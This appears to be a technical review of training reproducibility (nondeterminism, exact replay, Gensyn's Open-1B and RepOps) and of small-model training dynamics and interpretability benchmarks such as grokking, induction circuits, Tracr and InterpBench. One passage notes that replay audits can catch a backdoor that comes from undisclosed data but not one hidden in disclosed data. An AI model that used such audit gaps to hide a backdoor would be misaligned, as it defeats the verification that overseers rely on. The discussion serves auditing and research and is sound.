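Differences this small can grow during training instead of averaging out. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. After one pass through the training data, the two models differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The difference was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three.

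By the end of training, both models were about 90 percent accurate, so their final scores showed little of the divergence. Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 models that differed only in a one-bit change to a single weight. On average, two of these models disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images, compared with 10.7 percent when the initial weights, the data order and every other random factor varied at once. The results were similar for a small recurrent language model. Purely linear models did not diverge, but adding a single hidden layer made them diverge.

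The timing of the change matters too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training, changed one copy of a network at a chosen moment, and then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. They measured the loss barrier between the copies, which is how much the loss rises when the two sets of weights are mixed. A high barrier means the copies have settled into different low-loss regions. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a high barrier. Changes that small had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training, and halfway through, only changes as large as about 10 percent of the scale of the initial weights still produced a barrier.

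This seems to conflict with a result from Summers and Dinneen. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random factors vary, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the factors varied from the start. But their random differences continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same. The measures also differ, since two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual examples. A replay with slightly different rounding is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because it adds new errors at every step, though tiny ones.

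Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues tested transformers only during fine-tuning, where some language models became less stable after longer pretraining. The sensitive checkpoints in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* are another reason for caution. A researcher who retrains from the seed with slightly different arithmetic should expect a different model. Replaying 99 steps late in training is probably safer, but it's better to check a hash than to assume the replay matches.

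### Repeatable on one machine or on any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same result on different hardware, such as a laptop processor and a data-centre GPU.

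Most small testbeds need only determinism, which standard software can provide. PyTorch, the library behind most of these models, has a deterministic mode that replaces unpredictable operations and raises an error when it has no replacement. According to Yang and colleagues, this mode guarantees identical results only within one release of the library on one platform. Even a driver update can change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the final stage of compilation. Summers and Dinneen measured a modest slowdown, about 15 percent, from turning off unpredictable behavior in one Nvidia library.

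This limited guarantee is a good reason to keep checkpoints as well as the seed. If the GPU fails and the laboratory replaces it with a different model, retraining from the seed will probably give a different network. The checkpoints will still show the original run at 100-step intervals, even if the steps between them can no longer be recovered exactly.

GPUs from the same manufacturer can also give different results. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which should be 0.002. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S gave 0. This is puzzling because Badash and colleagues also found that the two chips' generations add numbers in the same pattern. The difference between the A100 and the newer H100 is easier to explain. When multiplying 16-bit matrices, the A100's matrix unit adds the first eight products to the running total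 and then the next eight, while the H100's adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more binary digit.

After working out these patterns, Badash and colleagues wrote simulators that run on ordinary processors. The simulators matched the GPUs to the last bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. With this approach, the original training program still runs at full speed, and whoever checks it does the extra work. The simulators cover only matrix multiplication, so they can't yet replay a whole training step.

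### Choosing checkpoints after the run

Determinism also lets a researcher decide which checkpoints to save after seeing the whole run. Truong needed this for the experiments on modular addition, which compared checkpoints from many runs, grouped by similar weight norm and training loss. The group boundaries depended on all the runs, so Truong couldn't tell during training which steps would be useful.

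Truong avoided storing every checkpoint by training each model twice. In the first pass, the program ran each model's training for 30,000 steps, saving no checkpoints but logging the loss, accuracy, weight norm and a hash of the model every 100 steps. A fixed rule then picked 145 steps from twenty runs. In the second pass, the program retrained each model from its seed and saved it only at those steps, after comparing the hash, loss and weight norm with the first pass. Any mismatch stopped the run, so a checkpoint from a diverged copy could not enter the experiment.

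Saving every 100 steps would have produced 6,000 checkpoints instead of 145. For a model with roughly 200,000 parameters, these would take up only about 15 gigabytes, so Truong could perhaps have kept them all and avoided the second pass. Replaying is more useful for larger models, or when a researcher wants a few states from hundreds of runs.

Exact replay depends on careful programming. Truong turned on PyTorch's deterministic mode so that unpredictable operations caused errors instead of warnings, and applied one of the GPU settings before loading PyTorch. When a program restores a checkpoint that is still in memory, the restored model and the checkpoint may share memory. The next training step then silently changes the checkpoint too, and the next replay starts from the wrong state. Truong's program checks for shared memory every time it restores a checkpoint.

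Logging a hash every 100 steps adds little to training time, but logging one at every step may add a lot. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing a one-billion-parameter model and its Adam averages took about 2.5 seconds on an Apple processor. If the time is proportional to size, a ten-million-parameter model takes about 0.025 seconds. Joseph's larger model took about 0.06 seconds per training step, so hashing at every step would add around 40 percent to its training time, and hashing every 100 steps would add less than half a percent.

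Widely spaced hashes are also enough to find the exact step at which two runs diverged. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure for this to settle disputes between companies that train models for others and report different results. The companies compare hashes from widely spaced checkpoints, retrain only the interval in which the first difference appears, and compare again at finer spacing. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they retrain less than 6 percent of the run. In the ten-million-parameter example, a researcher would compare 100 hashes and then replay at most 100 steps. The procedure's second stage compares the inputs and outputs of each operation within the step where the runs diverged. On a small testbed, this could identify the nondeterministic operation.

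### Open-1B

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training steps anyone can replay and check on different hardware. It is far larger than the testbeds here, but it shows what full reproducibility requires. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs, which took 80,957 steps and almost 28 days.

The arithmetic comes from RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. An early version by Arun and colleagues shows the main idea. The entries of a matrix product don't depend on each other, so RepOps computes them in parallel, in any order. Each entry is a sum, and RepOps adds its terms one by one in a fixed order. It also never fuses a multiplication with an addition. The library has to adopt the behavior of the least capable machine. For example, it turns subnormals into zero everywhere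 because Apple's GPUs can't keep them.

Open-1B uses a counter-based random number generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. The result is the same whichever thread or GPU computes it. An ordinary generator produces each number from its previous state, so its output depends on every earlier draw.

The training data form a single stream of numbered windows, each 4,097 tokens long. The seed and the data files determine their order, and each step uses a fixed range of windows. With R GPUs, GPU r processes the windows whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes each window, but the batch still contains the same windows.

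Donaghy and colleagues also had to fix the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients. Within each machine, or node, the program adds them in order of GPU number. Across the six nodes, it adds them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, with a set rule for any left over. The final division can also give different results, because ordinary processors divide directly while Nvidia's GPUs multiply by the reciprocal. The last digit can differ unless the divisor is a power of two, which it isn't with six nodes, so RepOps uses reciprocals on every machine.

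Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. To audit a step, a single computer does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, combines the gradients in the same order, updates the parameters and compares the result with the published hash. This works on consumer Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, but it is slow. Most steps took 28 seconds on the cluster, which suggests at least a quarter of an hour on a single H100 and longer on consumer hardware. Auditing a step between checkpoints also requires replaying the steps since the last checkpoint. Nobody could audit the whole run alone this way, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps.

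Exact replay was also useful during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint, so the program repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used hashes to confirm that each restart had continued the same run.

### The price of reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues compared the training speed of RepOps with that of optimized PyTorch. The speeds below are in tokens per second.

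| Version | One node | Six nodes | Slowdown on six nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 6.7× |

Donaghy and colleagues summarize the slowdown as a factor of about five. That figure compares 8-bit reproducible training with 16-bit ordinary training and leaves out the hashing. At equal precision the factor is almost nine, and on a single node it is about twelve. The gap narrows with more nodes partly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the cluster's slow network. The actual run used only about 5 percent of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed to train the model. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, roughly a fifth of the time on six nodes. Replay doesn't require the hashes, but an auditor needs them to check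 intermediate steps. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The model also learned slightly less well. By the end, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained in PyTorch on the same batches, which is like choosing among 22 percent more equally likely tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Because the PyTorch model used 16-bit arithmetic, the comparison can't separate the effect of reproducibility from that of lower precision. The lower precision is the more likely cause, since there is no obvious reason why adding numbers in a fixed order would hurt learning. A full 16-bit run with RepOps would separate the two effects, but it would have taken even longer.

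Fixing the order of addition can slow training less than this when the hardware stays the same. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20 percent in matrix-multiplication speed for one set of rewritten operations. When they forced a fixed order in a GPU compiler themselves, 19 of 27 operations stayed within 10 percent of their usual speed. They describe how DeepSeek made its whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic, reportedly with little or no loss of speed in most matrix multiplications. Most of Open-1B's slowdown therefore seems to come from supporting very different machines and from code that is not yet well optimized.

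Small models may slow down proportionally more, because small matrices leave less work to do in parallel. On an A100, the early version of RepOps made training take 1.7 times as long for a one-billion-parameter model but about four times as long for one with 66 million parameters. This slowdown is easy to accept for a testbed that normally trains in five minutes, and most researchers who use a single machine can avoid it.

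### What an exact replay proves

If a replayed step matches its hash, the recorded data, code and starting state produce the recorded result. A hidden training example or a secretly edited weight would almost certainly change the hash. For someone who built their own testbed, a match is also the best evidence that the log is complete, because the replay would most likely have diverged if the program had used anything missing from the log, such as a random number.

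But auditing one step of Open-1B doesn't verify the other 80,956, and the auditor has to trust RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. As Donaghy and colleagues argue, audits make it possible to detect a backdoor (a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model) if it comes from undisclosed data. A backdoor in the disclosed data would still replay perfectly, so someone would have to find it among 400 billion tokens.

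An exact replay also reproduces bugs in the training code. In an earlier attempt at training Open-1B, the gradients slowly grew after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues investigated the rising gradient norms and found that their 8-bit attention code was computing a gradient of zero for the queries, so the model could not learn them properly, and another parameter was growing to compensate. Every replay of that run would have produced the same zeros and the same hashes, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the bug.

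An exact replay still covers only one run. The models that Summers and Dinneen trained from almost identical starting weights gave different answers on about a tenth of the test images, and none was more correct than the others. Replaying one of them a hundred times would give the same answers every time, without showing which came from the task and which from chance differences in rounding. To separate the two, a researcher has to train with several seeds, and it helps to have a task whose correct answers are known in advance.

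## Experiments on tasks whose rule is known

Researchers who write the rule that generates the data can check every answer a model gives, so they can measure its progress toward the rule separately from its loss. Often they can also test every possible input. The best-studied example is modular addition, which adds numbers from 0 to p − 1 the way a clock adds hours, starting again at zero after p − 1. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can train a model on some of them and test it on all the rest.

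### Adding with sines and cosines

A network could simply memorize the sums, but trained networks often find a more compact method. They place each number on a circle, with the number a at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a sum that passes p − 1 has just gone past a full turn. Two identities give the position of the sum:

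cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a prime p, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

For example, when p = 7, 3 + 6 gives 2. At frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for the number 6. The first two identities give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The third identity gives the scores in the first row below, and the other rows repeat the calculation at higher frequencies.

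| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the margin can be tiny. With p = 113 and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers.

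*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports finding this method in a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors each score about −2. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of a and b. Attention and the feed-forward network combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum, and the output matrices apply the third identity.

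The best evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine per frequency) through which the feed-forward neurons influence the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113, or about 4.73, that uniform guessing would give. The account of individual neurons is less complete. A formula using a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons, and researchers have since disputed how the network combines its inputs.

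### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30 percent of the pairs, using all of those pairs at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing, which researchers call grokking, in 2022.

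Nanda and colleagues studied what happened before the jump using two progress measures, which change more smoothly than test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the five frequencies, and it measures how well the circular method works without the rest of the network's output. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

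| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built most of the circular method while its training and test losses were flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that it still failed on new pairs because the memorized solution added noise that overwhelmed the general one. Test accuracy jumped once weight decay had removed enough of the memorized solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks didn't grok.

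These measures work only in hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the finished network to learn which five frequencies mattered before they could go back and track them. They say they can't predict when a jump will come, and that their measures are specific to small networks on this task.

In their run, the training loss was flat partly because it was already close to zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a network can also improve while its training loss stays flat at a much higher level. They used p = 31 and did twenty training runs of a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Before these runs, they chose to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. Over those steps, the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8 percent, and every training answer was correct. Accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between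 92 and 98 percent.

They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations at intervals, using only the training pairs. In every run, this layer reached 90 percent accuracy on new pairs by step 6,500, more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. So the hidden layer contained the information needed for the right answers well before the network used it.

This result depends heavily on the setup. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual optimizer whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. Their recipe for deeper networks met its success criterion in nearly every run with three to five hidden layers, but in none after they changed the prime, the width or the update rule for the hidden layers. One-block transformers met a similar criterion in all twenty runs, but two-block transformers met it in none of ten, because they began to get training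 pairs wrong after generalizing. A lot of learning can therefore happen while the loss is flat, but these experiments don't establish how often it does.

### Predicting the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, proposed a formula for how long a network takes to generalize after memorizing its training data:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V is the sum of the squares of all the parameters. V_mem is its value when training accuracy first reaches 99 percent, and V* is the lower value at which the network generalizes. The learning rate is η and the weight decay is λ. At each step weight decay multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ, which alone would shrink V by a fraction of about 2ηλ. AdamW's updates partly counteract this, and the factor κ corrects for them. For a one-layer transformer κ is about 0.25, so V shrinks roughly a quarter as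 fast as it would under weight decay alone.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, V_mem was about 11,900 and V* was about 2,500, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. Halving the weight decay would double the delay if V_mem stayed the same.

Truong and colleagues estimated κ and V* from one setting and used them to predict the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the predictions were off by 17.7 percent on average. Runs with identical settings differ by about 20 percent, so the predictions could hardly have been more accurate. The average error rose to 23.3 percent on a wider set of 46 runs that included other primes, and it was 67 percent for p = 53. The formula also requires V_mem, so it can predict the delay only after the network has memorized its training data.

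The evidence that shrinking parameters cause grokking is weaker. In six runs, Truong and colleagues either held V constant or turned off weight decay once the network had memorized the data. None of the six grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. But these interventions also limited the change in the parameters' direction to about 12 degrees after memorization, compared with about 47 degrees by the time ordinary runs generalized.

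In three more runs, they shrank every parameter by 10 percent. According to the formula, this should have cut the delay by about 420 steps, but the median delay rose by 80. Three runs are too few to settle much, and the result fits Truong and colleagues' own view that both size and direction have to change. V may be a good measure of progress in a process that also depends on something else.

### Competing circuits for copying from context

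In an in-context bigram task, the right answer depends on the sequence, unlike in modular addition, where 3 and 6 always have the same sum. Each sequence lists several pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply the second. For example, after c k, m r, a t, s b, m, the answer is r.

A transformer can solve this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next position. In the example, the earlier head adds information about m to the position of r. When m appears again, the induction head attends to that position and copies r.

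*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* assigns each part of this circuit a strength that researchers can calculate from the weights. In a two-layer model, the circuit has three parts, which attend to the previous token, match the current token, and output the result. A fourth component stores fixed associations, such as the one between a first name and the surname that usually follows it.

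The fixed associations formed first and slowed the induction circuit, because tokens the model already predicts well produce almost no gradient. The paper derives the size of this effect. Suppose a fraction r of the sequences end in a rare token with no usual partner, and a fraction v of the rest pair the final token with an unusual partner. The induction circuit then receives about r + (1 − r)v of the gradient it would otherwise get. If r and v are both 10 percent, it receives about 19 percent. The derivation assumes a large vocabulary and orthogonal embeddings, so real models will follow it only roughly.

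A model with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. These three circuits have seven distinct parts in total. In the paper's twelve runs with different seeds, the parts that grew together showed which circuit was becoming dominant. To confirm the dominant circuit in a larger set of runs, the researchers kept only one circuit at a time and compared the losses.

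This larger set had several thousand runs, with different starting strengths for two of the parts that match tokens. As one might expect, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 did better when its own matching part started strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 did better when a part it doesn't use started strong, and the one in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start for a rival circuit's part as well as its own. The paper suggests that the rival held back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which helped the one in layers 1 and 2 develop. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by suppressing the rival during training.

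In these three-layer runs, the program also undid any change outside the seven parts after every update, so no unexpected circuit could form. A similar restriction made little difference in the two-layer model, but a five-layer model trained without one on a harder version of the task used parts the researchers hadn't expected. The four parts of the textbook solution reached only 59 percent accuracy on their own. Adding three unexpected parts raised this to 92 percent, close to the full model's 94.

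### What a model learns during a loss plateau

A model can improve suddenly without memorizing its training data. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on new random sequences at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize. The model reads sixteen numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. An input that starts 5, 9, 14 should give an output that starts 5, 14, 6. The loss stayed high for a while and then dropped sharply.

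During the plateau the model learned a partial solution, copying the first number correctly and getting most of the rest wrong. It also began to repeat itself, and after about 50 steps roughly 80 percent of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed. The hidden states at different output positions had become nearly parallel, so the later layers had little information for telling the positions apart.

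The rule specifies which inputs each output depends on, so Gopalani and Hu could measure the share of attention that went to those inputs. This share rose gradually from near zero to about 80 percent, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss had barely changed.

They then changed the attention directly. The model learned faster when they multiplied attention at the correct positions by ten, and slower when they reduced it. When they gave a new model the trained attention weights and embeddings, the remaining layers learned quickly with no real plateau. Supplying a trained feed-forward network or embeddings instead made little difference. These interventions are much better evidence than the timing alone that attention was the bottleneck on this task.

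### Models small enough to plot completely

In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) made videos of a model learning to add the first five of twelve tokens modulo 2 or 3. Each of its embeddings has two numbers, like those of the plus-sign network. The last seven tokens don't affect the answer, so an ideal model would give their positions the same embedding. The videos show how close these seven embeddings come to merging.

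The videos show two phases, in which the model first learns a useful arrangement of the inputs and then fits the classifier that separates the answers. They also helped Odonnat and colleagues trace some spikes in the loss to normalization layers. Such a layer divides a vector by its length, so if the vector is close to zero, a small update can move its normalized version to the opposite side of the circle.

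In the plus-sign network, Mahajne and Moldwin found that the even numbers spread apart while the odd numbers bunched together. This suits the task because the model must distinguish between even numbers after a plus sign but never has to output a particular odd number there. The position embeddings were ordered from earliest to latest, which lets the model favor the most recent even number.

Restricting a model to two dimensions may also change what it learns. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction makes their task harder. A complete picture of a two-dimensional network may therefore not show how a wider one solves the same problem.

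### Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Even for modular addition, researchers disagree about whether different networks use the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, and reports that networks with fixed, uniform attention use a different one, the Pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out its steps. The network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point halfway between them, and the feed-forward network then doubles its angle. The final score for an answer c is

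|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between a and b and weakens the signal for some pairs. For a = 3 and b = 6 with p = 7, the first factor is 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62 at the three frequencies, so the correct answer's total falls from 3 to about 1.75.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained networks of both kinds, Clock and Pizza, including two from the original study. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that in both networks the inputs to each group formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the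 Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than they first seemed. It leaves most of Nanda and colleagues' account intact, including the circles and the frequencies, but changes the step in which the network combines a and b. It is also a reason for caution about reverse-engineered mechanisms, since even this unusually thorough account needed revising.

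How similar the networks look depends on the level of detail. In a network that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the inputs to each group form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) rather than a disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more general method that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. Each frequency favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers (about four apart for p = 59 and frequency 15, for example), and combining several frequencies singles out the correct answer.

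Networks that share this method can still use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how frequencies emerge through a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which random starting weights give some candidate frequencies an advantage.

Induction circuits vary in a similar way. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, two five-layer models used different layers to solve a task with two successive lookups, and for one lookup, one model used positions while the other matched tokens. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), an induction circuit passes most of its information through a feed-forward network, although induction circuits don't need one. A researcher who has analyzed a model trained from one seed can reasonably expect a model from another seed to solve the task in a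 related way, but not necessarily with the same components.

### How far a clean rule resembles language

A single successful run proves that ordinary training can produce a particular mechanism. If measurements are frequent, it also shows the order in which the mechanism's parts appeared in that run. A language model has to learn many overlapping regularities at once, so it may not learn the same mechanism, or may learn its parts in a different order.

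Indirect object identification is the task of predicting, for example, that "Mary" comes next in "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small does this with several types of attention head working in sequence. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the sentences to three names and two markers, and a one-layer model with two heads solved them perfectly. One head mostly adds the signals for both names, while the other mostly adds the signal for the right name and subtracts the signal for the wrong one, so the wrong name's signals cancel.

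Adhikari argues that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because GPT-2 also has to do many other things. That may be true, but the simplified task is also much easier. It has only six names and 60 possible sequences, and the model trained on it saw all 60 in every batch, so there were no new sequences to test it on. The experiment can't separate the effect of training on one task from the effect of simplifying that task.

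Some evidence suggests that language models can also develop compact circuits for clean rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, uses the same small circuit for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The finding concerns the finished model, so it doesn't show whether the circuit formed gradually while the loss stayed flat, as it did in the small transformers.

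## Checking interpretability methods against a planted mechanism

When researchers report a circuit in an ordinary language model, they have no known correct circuit to compare it with. They usually switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task, but the result depends on how they switch components off. Developers of automatic circuit-finding tools have used GPT-2 small's published circuit for indirect object identification as a standard test. But when Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, replaced each component's activity with its activity on a different sentence, some components outside that circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Replacing the first feed-forward layer's activity changed almost every answer, yet the circuit omits this layer because the circuit's discoverers didn't study it. The test therefore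 penalizes tools that report this layer, perhaps wrongly.

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a mechanism in a network and checking whether the tool finds it. They can write the weights directly from a program or train the network to implement a chosen algorithm in chosen components.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. Select-aggregate operations pick out certain positions and average a value over them, like an attention head. This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

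```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x a c x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It turns the first line of the program into a feed-forward layer and the other two into an attention head. The head has to weight the selected positions equally and give the others no weight, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax. It then assigns the pieces to layers and writes out the matrices. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs.

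The planted mechanism is known exactly, but the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and it contains only the components its program needs (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) even trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. It reproduced more than 30 percent of them exactly, and more than 70 percent of its programs behaved the same as the originals.

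Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model above still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly what an interpretability method should find.

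### Training a network to hold a chosen algorithm

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the network to match the program by swapping activity between two inputs. Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. On the base input 1, 2, 3, it gives 6. If the first sum comes from the source input 4, 5, 6 instead, the program gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that stores the first sum in one attention head should also give 12 when a researcher replaces that head's output on the base input with its output on the source input.

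Gupta and colleagues use a stricter version with three loss terms:

L = w₁ · loss(N(b), y) + w₂ · loss(N(b; C ← s), P(b; V ← s)) + w₃ · loss(N(b; U ← s), y)

N is the network, P the program, b the base input, s the source input and y the correct answer for b. V is a variable in the program, C the component that should hold it, and U a component with no role in the program. The arrow means that the component or variable takes the value it has when the input is s. The first term rewards correct answers, the second makes C behave like V, and the third makes the network's answer independent of U. The original method has only the first two terms.

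The third term is necessary because a network can satisfy the other terms while its spare components interfere. For example, one component might compute 3x + 2, as intended, while two spare components add x and −x, which cancel. The network's answers are right, and swapping in the main component's value from another input has the right effect. But if x is 2 and the first spare component takes its value from an input where x is 5, the output is 11 instead of 8. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the third term, spare components often affected the answers.

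The strict version may also have a loophole, because it originally swapped only one spare component at a time. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) suspected that two spare components could learn to compensate for each other, so they swap a random subset that includes each spare component with probability one half.

### InterpBench

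InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam keywords, and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so a tool can wrongly select spare heads. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

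In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues used for their main tests, swapping a component outside the circuit never changed more than 9 percent of the answers. In 11 of those networks, swapping any component inside the circuit changed nearly all the answers. Setting components to zero separated the two groups much less clearly. In one network, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least three quarters of the answers when set to zero. Strict training allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and setting the component to zero removes that constant. This probably explains much of the difference, though some cases remain unexplained. The planted circuit therefore shows which components carry information about the input, but not necessarily every component that the network needs.

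Gupta and colleagues tested five ways of finding circuits:

- ACDC works backward from the output, removing connections one at a time and restoring any whose removal changes the output too much.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all the removals at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients along a path between two inputs, which gives better estimates.
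- Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. A second version does the same for connections.

ACDC scored significantly higher than all the other methods except EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two are equally good, but a nonsignificant difference across 16 networks is weak evidence that they are. They also found that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores. This may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary model.

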